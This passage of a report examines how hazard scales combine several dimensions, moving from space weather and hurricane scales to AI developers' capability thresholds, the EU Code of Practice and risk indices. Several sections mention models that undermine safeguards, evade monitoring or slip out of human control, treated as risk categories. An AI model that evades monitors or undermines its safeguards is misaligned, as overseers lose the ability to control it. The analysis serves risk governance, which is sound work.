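A service can also rate its dimensions separately. Since 1999, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has rated space weather on three scales from 1 to 5: G for geomagnetic storms, S for solar radiation storms and R for radio blackouts. NOAA's Bill Murtagh explains the choice in the Space.com article *'A lot has changed'*. An eruption on the Sun first sends out a flare, which can black out radio, then energetic protons, and finally a cloud of solar material that disturbs the Earth's magnetic field.

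*S4 (Severe) Solar Radiation Storm in Progress* (2026) and *G4 (Severe) Geomagnetic Storm Levels Reached* (2026) are NOAA notices about 19 January 2026. If NOAA had published only the highest level that day, that level would have been 4, the same as for either storm alone. A power company that prepares for geomagnetic storms would not have known whether the 4 referred to one.

Pechkis, Ross and colleagues (2025) reviewed the system for NOAA in *Revisions to NOAA's Space Weather Scales*, after gathering views from nearly 500 people. Of the participants, 75% used the G scale, 50% used S and 46% used R. This is a good reason to keep the hazards separate, because a single level would alert many people to events that don't affect them.

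Separate scales can still confuse people about the cause. Participants reported that users mix up the S and R scales because they associate R with radiation. Some people in aviation found the name "Solar Radiation Storm" alarming and took the scale as a guide to health risk on flights, which it measures poorly. Pechkis and colleagues suggest renaming both scales. A few participants wanted to merge the R, S and G scales into one general alert, such as "Red/Severe", that would send users to a website for details. The review lists this option, but not among its main suggestions. NOAA was still showing the three scales separately in August 2026.

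A rule can keep its inputs in order and still rank events differently from the harm they do to a particular user, a mismatch that only records of harm can reveal. The same review gives an example from a power grid operator, which recorded the largest currents that five geomagnetic storms induced in its network. Three G3 storms produced 12, 13 and 20 amps, while a G4 storm produced only 9.

Many participants wanted scales based on effects for this reason, but experts thought too little was known about the effects on different users and in different places. The UK Met Office has partly done this with a colour-coded chart of the expected interference for each radio frequency band and for satellite navigation. Forecasters can improve the calculation behind the chart without changing what users see, so users don't have to rewrite their procedures.

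### How the hurricane scale came to rate wind alone

The Saffir-Simpson scale, which rates hurricanes from Category 1 to Category 5, once covered more than wind. Its earliest published versions, from 1972, gave each category a range of storm surge, the rise in sea level that a storm pushes ashore. Schott, Landsea and colleagues explain in *The Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale* that it also used central air pressure as a stand-in for wind, because aircraft didn't routinely measure wind speed accurately until 1990.

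The surge ranges were unreliable because surge depends on wind strength and also on a storm's size, its forward speed, the angle at which it meets the coast and the depth of the water near the shore.

| Hurricane | Category | Hurricane-force winds reached | Peak surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charley, Florida, 2004 | 4 | 25 miles from the centre | About 7 feet |
| Ike, Texas, 2008 | 2 | 125 miles from the centre | About 20 feet |

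In *Soliciting Comments for Experimental Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Scale Revision* (2009), the National Weather Service called the surge ranges "frequently incorrect" for categories that depended only on wind, and proposed removing them on a trial basis for the 2009 season. *New Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale Is Implemented for the 2010 Hurricane Season* (2010) announced that the change was permanent. Forecasters would instead estimate flooding directly in their advisories.

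The correction was sensible, because the old scale had inferred one of wind and surge from the other, often wrongly, instead of combining them. But the remaining number is based on wind, which caused about 8% of direct deaths from Atlantic hurricanes and tropical storms in the United States between 1963 and 2012, compared with 49% for storm surge and 27% for flooding from rain, according to figures on the blog of the American Meteorological Society. *Continental United States direct Atlantic tropical cyclone fatalities*, which covers a longer period ending in 2024, attributes 36% of deaths to freshwater flooding and 33% to surge. Water accounts for about 80% in total.

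As a rule for wind, surge and rain, the scale passes the order test, because more surge or rain never lowers the category. It fails the eclipsing test for both surge and rain. For example, Tropical Storm Allison dropped about 900 millimetres of rain near its Texas landfall in 2001 without reaching Category 1. The scale should easily pass the test for cause, because the category always refers to wind, but that helps only if the public knows it. Hurricane Sally, a Category 2 storm, brought about 30 inches of rain in 2020. People surveyed afterwards said they usually evacuate only for Category 3 and above, and many said the rain surprised them.

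The National Hurricane Center's *Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale* page now warns that the rating does not account for storm surge, rainfall flooding or tornadoes. International alerts have had a similar gap. *Tropical Cyclones effects*, an undated page from the Global Disaster Alert and Coordination System (GDACS), says that the highest cyclone alert level is based on wind and that a combined version is under development.

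### Combining wind, surge and rain

Bloemendaal and colleagues (2021), in *Adequately reflecting the severity of tropical cyclones using the new Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale*, proposed a replacement, the TCSS. It grades wind, surge and rain separately from 0 to 5, with the existing Saffir-Simpson limits for wind, and then combines them:

- The final category is never lower than the highest of the three.
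- If two hazards share the highest category and it is 3 or 4, the final category is one higher.
- A storm reaches a new Category 6 if two hazards are at 5, or if one is at 5 and the other two are at 4.

A plain sum of the categories would not work, because it would rank a storm with categories 5, 0 and 0 (total 5) below one with 2, 2 and 2 (total 6). Bloemendaal and colleagues therefore convert each category to points that rise steeply, add the points and read off the final category. They regard this as easier to program than a decision tree.

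| Storm and landfall | Wind, surge, rain | Saffir-Simpson | TCSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allison, Texas, 2001 | 0, 1, 5 | Tropical storm | 5 |
| Katrina, Louisiana and Mississippi, 2005 | 3, 5, 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Ike, Texas, 2008 | 2, 5, 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Matthew, Cuba, 2016 | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Wilma, Mexico, 2005 | 4, 5, 5 | 4 | 6 |

Three hazards with six grades each make 216 cells and 540 single steps, and the TCSS passes the order test on every step. When one hazard rises a grade above the others, the storm may lose the bonus level, but its highest hazard category also goes up by one, so the final category does not fall. For example, (3, 3, 1) and (4, 3, 1) are both Category 4.

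However, the wording of the rules leaves one combination unclear. A storm at 4, 3 and 3 gets no bonus in the original description, which requires the third hazard to be lower than the matching pair. A later summary by some of the same researchers says only that two major hazards of the same category raise the final category by one, which could make this storm a 5. A computer can work out the category from the points, and a printed table of all 216 combinations would let people look it up.

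The TCSS also passes the eclipsing test, because a single 5 always gives at least Category 5. It fails the strict ambiguity test by design, since Matthew reaches Category 5 with no hazard above 4. The evidence for raising the category this way is thin. The TCSS rates 16 of the 20 costliest US storms from 1996 to 2018 at Category 3 or above, but using only the highest hazard score might have done almost as well. Matthew is the only one of the 14 storms in Category 5 or 6 with no hazard at 5. Bloemendaal and colleagues acknowledge that the scale doesn't model interactions between hazards, such as a surge that stops rivers from draining into the sea.

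Nor has anyone shown that, on the shared scale, a 3 for surge does as much damage as a 3 for wind. For surge and rain, the designers chose the lowest and highest limits from storm reports and rainfall definitions, then spaced the others evenly between them.

The rating also depends on location. Sandy, one of the costliest storms on the list, rates only Category 2 at its landfall in 2012, but the surge around New York City, about 150 kilometres away, would have rated Category 5. The designers intend the scale for local forecasts, which would let each town see its own profile.

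### Do coastal residents then name the main hazard?

In *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system*, Mol, Bloemendaal and colleagues (2025) tested the TCSS on 4,000 residents of US coastal states. Each participant read warnings for ten invented hurricanes that gave either the Saffir-Simpson category or the TCSS category. Everyone saw the wind speed, surge height and rainfall. The TCSS group also saw a category in brackets after each measurement, such as "Category 5" after 31 inches of rain.

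The TCSS group correctly identified the main hazard in an average of 3.7 of the ten storms, and the Saffir-Simpson group in 1.3. Wind was the main hazard in only two storms, so answering "wind" every time would have scored 2. Scores were low partly because the marking was strict. Under looser criteria, the average across both groups doubled from 2.5 to 5, and the TCSS group still did better. Many of its members got all ten right, but surprisingly many people in both groups got none or one.

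Identifying the main hazard seems to affect how people prepare, although the evidence is only a correlation. Participants who identified rain as the main hazard were about 15 percentage points more likely to plan on using sandbags, and those who identified surge were about 12 points more likely. The scale's own effect on these plans was too small to meet the study's standard of proof.

The results for evacuation were mixed. Participants rated their intention to leave from 1 to 5. For the four storms that the TCSS placed at least two categories higher, the average was 4.3 with the TCSS and 4.1 with Saffir-Simpson. For the two storms with the same category on both scales, the average was lower with the TCSS, at 2.7 compared with 3.1. Mol and colleagues suggest that 8 feet of surge sounds frightening until people see it labeled Category 2. If so, the labels may reduce exaggerated fear, but one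 of these two storms was a Category 3, a level at which many people decide whether to leave. The study also measured intentions about imaginary storms, not actual evacuations.

The experiment can't show that the combined category helped anyone name the hazard. A 5 on its own could mean wind, surge or rain, so participants probably identified the hazard mainly from the separate categories in brackets. A third group shown only those three categories would show what the combined category adds.

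## How AI safety frameworks combine capability domains

AI developers rate their models in several domains, such as biology, cybersecurity and AI research, and set capability thresholds in each. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer must act, for example by adding safeguards before release. OpenAI and Anthropic both began with one overall level per model and later moved to separate thresholds. But they still use the worst-dimension rule for much of what they do, and the definitions of the domains also contain aggregation rules.

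### One overall rating for GPT-4o

Under its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The highest of the four became the model's overall rating. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) reports Low ratings in three categories and a borderline Medium rating for persuasion, which made the model's overall rating Medium.

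The persuasion score depended on a few strong results. Overall, the model's written arguments were no more persuasive than human writers', but they did better in three of 12 comparisons.

OpenAI could release any model that scored medium or below with its safeguards in place, so the rating didn't prevent GPT-4o's release. Four categories with four possible ratings each give 256 possible profiles, 15 of which are medium overall. Readers therefore couldn't tell GPT-4o from a model that was medium in every category by the overall rating alone, but OpenAI also published the category scores, which showed what caused the rating.

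### Separate thresholds since 2025

The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has no overall rating. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research), each with two thresholds, High and Critical. It no longer tracks persuasion. A category must now meet five conditions to be tracked, one of which is that the harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy. A gradual loss of trust in the news, which persuasion could cause, would probably not meet that condition.

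The thresholds lead to different duties in each category.

| Category | Duties at High | Duties at Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Strong security; safeguards against misuse before release | Halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards |
| Cybersecurity | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use | The same |
| AI self-improvement | Strong security | The same |

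OpenAI's framework works like a lookup table that returns a list of duties instead of a colour. Several of these duties follow the worst-dimension rule. OpenAI must apply strong security once any of the three categories reaches High, and must halt development if any reaches Critical without suitable safeguards. It also won't release a model that reaches High in a category until it has sufficiently reduced the risk in that category, so a low-risk result in biology can't offset a high-risk one in cybersecurity.

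One part of OpenAI's framework treats abilities as factors of a single hazard. OpenAI studies several further abilities without setting thresholds for them, including a model's ability to undermine its safeguards. If a model has that ability and is also High or Critical in any tracked category, OpenAI has to show that the safeguards would hold up against it. This is a worst-dimension rule inside an all-of rule, because both conditions must be met but any one category can meet the second. Requiring both makes sense because deceiving a monitor does little harm by itself but could remove the protection against other harms.

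The 2025 levels also describe only what a model can do, and OpenAI judges the safeguards separately. OpenAI can therefore release a model rated Critical. Under the 2023 rules, it could have released such a model only if safeguards lowered the model's release score to medium.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had concluded the framework no longer suited the systems it was building. By early December OpenAI did not appear to have published the new version, and it is unclear how it would change the levels. The conditions for Critical in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, match those of 2025, and the company's November ratings use the same three categories.

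### Do High and Critical mean the same in every category?

OpenAI uses the same definitions across capability domains. High means that a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and Critical means that it could create an unprecedented kind of threat. Severe harm means death or serious injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The shared definitions give some reason to treat the levels as comparable across domains, much as legal standards do for an air quality index of 100 across pollutants.

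Self-improvement is the hardest domain to compare with the others. A model reaches High in this domain if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. That is an early sign of a possible danger, while High in biology means a model could help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. Accordingly, High in self-improvement requires only strong security. Adding up the levels, or treating the two Highs as equally bad, would be hard to defend.

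### Rules inside the categories

Each category already combines several abilities, and the wording of its threshold determines how. The Critical threshold for cybersecurity is a worst-dimension rule because a model meets it if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general instruction.

OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and uses them as indicators for its whole category of biological and chemical threats, because biological weapons could do more damage. The rating therefore depends mostly on biological capability. This can cause eclipsing within the category, since a model that was unusually good at chemistry but ordinary at biology might not reach High. OpenAI says it will build safeguards against both kinds of threat, so the weakness is in detecting chemical capability.

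OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for meeting legal requirements in California and the European Union, contains a less clear case. It has three tiers for loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. In Tier 2, a model works about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection. In Tier 1, the model is less able and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations.

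A model with expert skill but no ability to evade fits neither the Tier 1 nor the Tier 2 description. If Tier 2 requires both abilities, the model stays in Tier 1, and if either is enough, it moves up to Tier 2. The "and/or" between hail and wind in the storm warnings was ambiguous in the same way. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, and a later version could resolve the ambiguity by specifying "and" or "or".

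OpenAI also describes treating a model as having crossed a threshold when the company couldn't rule that out. This is sensible for each category, but the chance of at least one false alarm rises with the number of categories, as it does with the number of pollutants. If OpenAI had an independent 10% chance of wrongly rating a safe model High in each of three categories, about 27% of safe models would get at least one High rating. These false alarms may be acceptable, since they usually lead to stronger security than the model needed.

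### Astra and Sol

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. Their ratings come from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the card's assessment in full in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The table also includes the earlier GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI rated under the same framework.

| Category | GPT-5.6 models | GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
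| Cybersecurity | High | Critical | Critical |
| Biological and chemical | High | High | High |
| AI self-improvement | Below High | Below High | High |
| Highest level | High | Critical | Critical |

Astra is the first model OpenAI has released publicly with a High rating in self-improvement. If OpenAI still published only the highest level, Astra and Sol would have the same rating. Three categories with three possible results each allow 27 profiles, and the 19 that contain at least one Critical would all be published as Critical.

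The difference between the two models adds no formal requirement. A High rating in self-improvement requires strong security, which both models already need for biology and cybersecurity. In practice, OpenAI did more than this. Mowshowitz describes heightened monitoring and alignment checks, but doubts they would be enough if they mattered most. The separate rating still helps people outside the company judge how close AI is to speeding up its own development.

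A Critical rating in one category can also make people less careful about the others. Mowshowitz doubts that the two models deserve Critical in biology but isn't sure, and would worry more about that question if they weren't already Critical in cybersecurity. That is reasonable to the extent that the same safeguards, such as strong security, cover both dangers. But a filter that catches requests to attack a power grid does nothing about requests to make a virus more contagious.

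### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, gave each model one AI Safety Level (ASL), based on the biosafety levels used for laboratories. In October 2024 the company introduced separate capability thresholds for CBRN weapons and AI research, and kept the ASL labels for the sets of safeguards a model needs. The thresholds then determined the overall level.

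Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because of one domain. It could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for CBRN weapons, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. The limits on use narrowly targeted those weapons. A reader who saw only "ASL-3" might have assumed that Anthropic had found the model generally dangerous.

Anthropic changed the policy again in February 2026, withdrawing a commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's control over it, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections. It also dropped the policy's cyber category that year.

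Dropping a category can matter more than changing the aggregation rule, because any rule combines only the categories in the framework. If OpenAI removed cybersecurity from its framework, the highest level for both Astra and Sol would fall from Critical to High, even though neither model had changed. A developer can still test for cyber skills and restrict them outside its main policy, but it then has no published threshold at which it must act.

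Google DeepMind has rated domains separately since the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and it does not give a model a combined level. The September 2025 version sets thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. It also takes an exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control.

That version added harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its main framework. A model that was dangerous only because it could manipulate people could therefore cross a threshold in that version but none in OpenAI's main framework, even if the two companies' rules for combining domains were similar.

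### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It names four systemic risks: CBRN threats, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Developers who sign it must decide whether each risk is acceptable and whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable. The Code doesn't prescribe a formula for combining the four judgements into the overall one.

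The Code is similarly flexible about how developers express each risk. It accepts a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). One developer can call a risk "moderate", a second can place it in a matrix as unlikely with a high impact, and a third can give a probability range and a range of damage in euros. Only the third format gives the quantities needed to calculate an expected loss. An outsider couldn't combine all three, or even rank them, without deciding how many euros of expected damage count as "moderate".

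The Code also requires a safety margin, so that a developer stops somewhat short of the level it considers unacceptable. The margin has to allow for tests that underestimate a model, abilities that improve after testing, and safeguards that people get around. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave the margin out.

OpenAI reviews the tiers for each category, allows for safety margins, and then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. It gives no rule for combining the tiers. It sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, because it considers monitoring after release a better protection than testing beforehand. That may be right for influence campaigns, which are easier to spot in use than in a laboratory. But it leaves one of the Code's four dimensions without a tier when OpenAI makes its decision, so the overall judgement can't follow from the tiers alone.

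OpenAI's two documents also use different scales for harm. The legal document covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. Yet the legal document's Tier 3 for cyber offence has almost the same wording as the framework's Critical level.

### Should one unacceptable risk condemn the whole model?

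Ziosi and colleagues reviewed how developers manage risk and found that developers mostly consider each risk separately when deciding whether to accept it. Rules for combining the risks are "often absent or left implicit". The review leaves open whether one unacceptable risk should make a model's overall risk unacceptable.

OpenAI has in effect treated one capability domain as enough to delay a model. In August 2026 it slowed the release of an earlier Astra model because of its cyber abilities alone. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading AI company had slowed work on one of its own models for that reason. Constantin reported that OpenAI also paused training for about two weeks. On 1 September the company confirmed that the model was the first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity and said the model needed stronger safeguards. Nothing in OpenAI's rules allowed a lower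 rating in biology to offset the Critical rating.

Older industries sometimes let a company accept a higher risk in one place if it achieves an equal or greater reduction somewhere else. Ziosi and colleagues describe this principle, which is called "globally at least equivalent". For example, a railway might keep a slightly more dangerous level crossing and spend the money on signals that save more lives. The two risks can be compared because both are measured in passengers' deaths.

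AI risks have no such common unit. They include financial losses from cyberattacks, deaths from weapons, and damage to public trust or to people's rights. Weighing one against another would require deciding, for example, how many deaths are as bad as a manipulated election. Giving each risk a veto avoids such comparisons, which is a strong practical argument for vetoes while nobody can agree on how to make them.

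But a veto doesn't account for several moderate risks that add up. If a developer accepts up to a 1% annual chance of disaster in each of four independent domains, it may be accepting almost 4% overall. Similarly, a model just below High in all three of OpenAI's categories triggers none of the duties that come with High. Nobody seems to have shown whether such a model is much more dangerous than one that is just below High in a single category. The domains could well reinforce each other. For example, OpenAI acknowledges that a model that is good at hacking and can work alone for long periods might get past the monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control every other risk.

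Outsiders can do little to check how a developer weighs these considerations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. When a developer doesn't state its rule for combining risks, a reviewer has no function to test and can't run even the simple order test from the previous section.

### The Systemic Risk Index

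One public index combines the Code's four domains into a single number. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 existing benchmarks. They measured how models respond to harmful requests, whereas the developers' thresholds concern what models can do. Higher scores are safer.

The researchers rewrote each item in several ways meant to preserve the harm. They changed the wording, formality or framing, or asked the model to reconsider its answer. They also placed the request in a realistic work setting with documents and a job for the model to do. Results on the original items don't count towards the score, because a model may have seen them in training.

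Dashboard users can choose between two summaries. The average includes all the rewritten versions of each item. The worst case takes each item's lowest score across its versions, then averages these over the items in a domain. The 18 models score 14 to 37 points lower in the worst case than on the average.

Some of that drop is built into the method, because the lowest of several results can't be higher than their average. Suppose a model responds safely to 90% of requests, and each item has five versions. If its failures are random, it responds safely to all five versions of only 59% of items, so its score drops from 90 to 59. If it always fails on the same items, the score stays at 90. The size of the drop therefore shows how much a model's behaviour depends on the way someone asks.

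Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and Google's Gemma 4 31B have almost the same average score, 72.4 and 72.3. Their worst-case scores are 35.8 for Llama and 50.3 for Gemma. The worst-case scores matter more when a user can rephrase a request until it works.

The overall ranking barely changes. Of the 153 pairs of models, only five switch places, and no model moves by more than two. The choice of summary matters a lot to a service with a fixed cut-point, but much less to someone who only wants to know which models behave better.

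The dashboard's published overall scores match the plain average of the four domain scores, so this worst case is not a worst-dimension rule across domains. A good result on weapons can still make up for a bad one on manipulation. The next table compares the overall scores for nine companies with each company's lowest domain score.

| Company | Overall score | Lowest domain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 73.5 | 59.8, manipulation |
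| OpenAI | 67.5 | 55.4, manipulation |
| xAI | 59.6 | 41.4, manipulation |
| Z.ai | 59.3 | 48.1, manipulation |
| Google | 50.9 | 37.4, manipulation |
| Alibaba | 48.3 | 39.1, manipulation |
| Meta | 33.9 | 31.3, manipulation |
| DeepSeek | 31.6 | 23.5, cyber offence |
| Mistral | 17.9 | 9.4, CBRN |

Ranking the companies by their lowest domain score would put Z.ai above xAI and Alibaba above Google. It would also make manipulation, the domain with the least reliable tests, decide the overall score for seven of the nine companies. A human rater compared a sample of rewritten test items with the originals and found that 83% still tested the same harm overall, but only 67% did for manipulation. In that domain, half still did after changes of wording or formality, though there were just eight pairs for each kind of change. There is also no evidence that 50 points on manipulation is as bad as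 50 points on weapons.

The dashboard also lets users take account of how capable a model is. With s for the safety score, c for a capability score out of 100 and w for the weight on capability, the formula is:

Score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

This is a product rule, but it multiplies safety by lack of ability. With w = 0.5, a weak model that usually behaves badly (s = 10, c = 5) scores 31, while a powerful model that usually behaves well (s = 90, c = 65) scores 56 and looks much safer.

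Harmful behaviour and ability are closer to being factors of one hazard, since a model that can't do anything can't do much harm. Multiplying them as (100 − s) × c, where s is the safety score and c is ability, gives 450 for the feeble model and 650 for the powerful one, which reverses the order. The product isn't a measure of risk either, because neither input is a probability. But whenever both terms have some weight, the dashboard gives its worst possible result to a model with no ability and a safety score of zero, which can't be right if the two are factors of one hazard.

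Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the dashboard freely and then answer 13 questions. Twenty said they understood what the score represented, and 17 said they could tell which of the two summaries they were looking at. Only ten said they understood what the score does not represent. The participants were a convenience sample and rated their own understanding, and none of the questions tested whether they could name the domain behind a company's grade.

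## Choosing a rule for AI thresholds in several domains

Suppose a reviewer turns OpenAI's ratings into numbers, with 0 for below High, 1 for High and 2 for Critical. GPT-6.2 Astra then scores (2, 1, 1) for cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement, and GPT-6.2 Sol scores (2, 1, 0). The table compares them with two imaginary models.

| Model | Profile | Maximum | Mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
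| Astra | (2, 1, 1) | 2 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Sol | (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| High in every domain | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Below High in every domain | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sol's mean rating is 1, which corresponds to High, although Sol is Critical in cybersecurity. Lowering the cut-point for Critical doesn't solve the problem, because a model that is Critical in one domain and below High in the other two averages 0.67, the same as a model that is High in two domains and below High in the third. A cut-point low enough to catch the first model would wrongly rate as Critical four of the eight profiles that contain no Critical rating.

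The product rule gives Sol a score of 0, as if it were harmless. Of the 19 profiles with a Critical rating, 12 also contain a zero and therefore score 0. But a zero means only that a model hasn't reached a threshold, not that it has no ability. Numbering the levels 1, 2 and 3 removes the zeros, but Sol then scores 6, lower than the model with three High ratings, which scores 8.

The maximum gives both models the right level but doesn't distinguish between them. Whether that matters depends on what the developer is deciding, and the developer can use different rules for different decisions.

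| Decision | Suitable rule | Result for Astra and Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which safeguards against misuse to apply | A separate trigger for each domain | Critical-level safeguards for cyber, High-level for biology |
| How well to protect the model's weights | Maximum | The same strong security for both |
| Whether two abilities are dangerous together | Lookup table | Depends on abilities that the three ratings don't cover |
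| Whether models are becoming more dangerous over time | Composite, published with the profile | Needs finer scores than three levels |

### Separate triggers for safeguards in one domain

A misuse filter usually covers only one domain. If the biology filter were set by the highest rating in any domain, Sol's cyber rating would tighten it, and vaccine researchers would get more refusals with no benefit. Separate triggers also limit the effect of a false alarm in the cyber tests to the cyber safeguards.

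Separate triggers also work when the ratings aren't comparable across domains, because the developer only needs to know which safeguards each rating calls for.

Release decisions are harder to separate by domain because a model's abilities are usually released together, so crossing the threshold in any one domain must be enough to block release. The developer can sometimes still release the model by offering the risky functions only to vetted customers.

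### The maximum for protections that can't be split

A model's weights are the numbers that store what it learned in training. Someone who steals them gets all of the model's abilities and can remove the filters. The developer can't protect the cyber abilities more securely than the rest, so security for the weights has to meet the strictest requirement set for any domain.

It is better to take the maximum of the security requirements than of the capability ratings, because the requirements are all on the same scale and the ratings may not be comparable. Suppose a developer has five levels of security and decides that a model's cyber rating requires level 4, its biology rating level 3 and its self-improvement rating level 4. The model then needs level 4 security.

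The maximum can still be too low. If spies want the model for its research ability and criminals want it for hacking, the developer faces more attempted thefts than either group would make alone. The developer could add a level of security in such cases, much as South Korea's air quality index adds points when several pollutants are high.

### A table for abilities that are dangerous together

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that an ability may be below the level of concern until a model combines it with another. For example, a model that can work alone for days may be safe if monitoring reliably catches its mistakes, and a model that can evade monitoring may do little harm if it handles only short, supervised tasks.

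| | Monitoring works reliably | The model can often evade monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Short, supervised tasks | Ordinary checks | Ordinary checks |
| Can work alone for days | Ordinary checks | No use without new controls |

The maximum rule would trigger the alarm in three of these four cells, whereas the table triggers it in one. The developer can add more pairs to the table without changing the existing cells.

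A table can also include factors other than abilities, such as access. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that can plan sophisticated attacks only when it has advanced reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a computer system. The developer can withdraw that access, which moves the model to a safer cell without retraining.

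Dangerous combinations are hard to find because there are many to check. Ten abilities form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors work through the pairs, but for larger groups they prefer a catalogue of known and imagined threats. This is practical, but the table will miss any combination that nobody thought of.

### Composites for following trends

A composite score is safer to use when no release decision depends on it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. These figures show how much room companies have to improve, and later scores could show whether they did. But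 the scores measure written commitments, so a high score wouldn't mean a company's models were safe.

Some composite scores correct for compensation, in which high scores in some areas offset low scores in others. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) averages a country's scores in five areas, then deducts 4% if the government has used one AI system that poses an unacceptable risk, rising to 10% for four or more. The stated aim is to ensure that strengths elsewhere don't offset such failures, but the deduction only reduces this effect. A country with a raw score of 80 and four such systems still gets 72, ahead of one with 70 and none.

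*AURA* (2025), a framework for rating the actions of AI agents, uses a weighted sum because it preserves order and lets some dimensions have little or no weight. It adds a measure of variance, which can show that one or two dimensions account for most of a low average. The variance distinguishes Sol (0.67) from a model that is High in every domain (zero), although both have a mean of 1.

However, variance is not a reliable warning of a high score. On a scale from 0 to 4, the profiles (4, 1, 1) and (0, 3, 3) both have a mean of 2 and a variance of 2, but only the first contains a 4. Publishing the highest score next to the average would be simpler and would always distinguish profiles that contain a 4 from those that don't.

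### Expected harm as a common scale

The rules so far do not compare the size of cyber and biological dangers. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest making this comparison with risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe a harm may be, in units such as expected deaths or dollars of damage. A developer could then set equally strict limits for cyberattacks and weapons. Capability thresholds that developers set without this step may allow much more risk in one domain than in another.

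The units have to be absolute. As Koessler and colleagues note, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. So if a model doubles the risk in two domains, the two dangers aren't necessarily equal.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, turn the idea into a formula. They divide misuse into pathways, each with its own kind of attacker and target. For one pathway:

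Added harm = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. Subscripts 1 and 0 mark values with and without the AI model. When an attack has several steps, P is the product of the steps' conditional probabilities. If a step can succeed by either of two independent routes, with chances a and b, its probability is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), so chances of 10% and 20% give 28%.

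The formula then adds the pathways and multiplies the total by a factor for the release conditions. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for open weights, which anyone can copy and modify. Adding the pathways makes sense because they are parallel hazards, whereas N, P and h are multiplied because they are factors of a single hazard.

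The following numbers are invented.

| Pathway | Without AI | With AI | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small frauds | 10,000 × 2% × $50,000 = $10 million | 15,000 × 3% × $50,000 = $22.5 million | $12.5 million |
| A few large attacks | 20 × 1% × $500 million = $100 million | 20 × 1.5% × $500 million = $150 million | $50 million |

Public access would add $62.5 million of expected harm a year. Open weights would add $125 million if their factor were 2, and a release to vetted customers only would add $6.25 million if its factor were 0.1. With a limit of $20 million, only the release to vetted customers would be acceptable, so whether a model is acceptable can depend on who can use it.

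Using one factor for the whole release assumes that vetting works equally well against every attacker. If vetting prevents 95% of the added harm from fraud but only half of that from large attacks, the remaining harm is 0.05 × $12.5 million + 0.5 × $50 million, or about $25.6 million, which exceeds the limit. In the fuller version of their cyber formula, Anterola and colleagues allow for such differences by using a separate factor for each pathway.

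### Where the numbers come from

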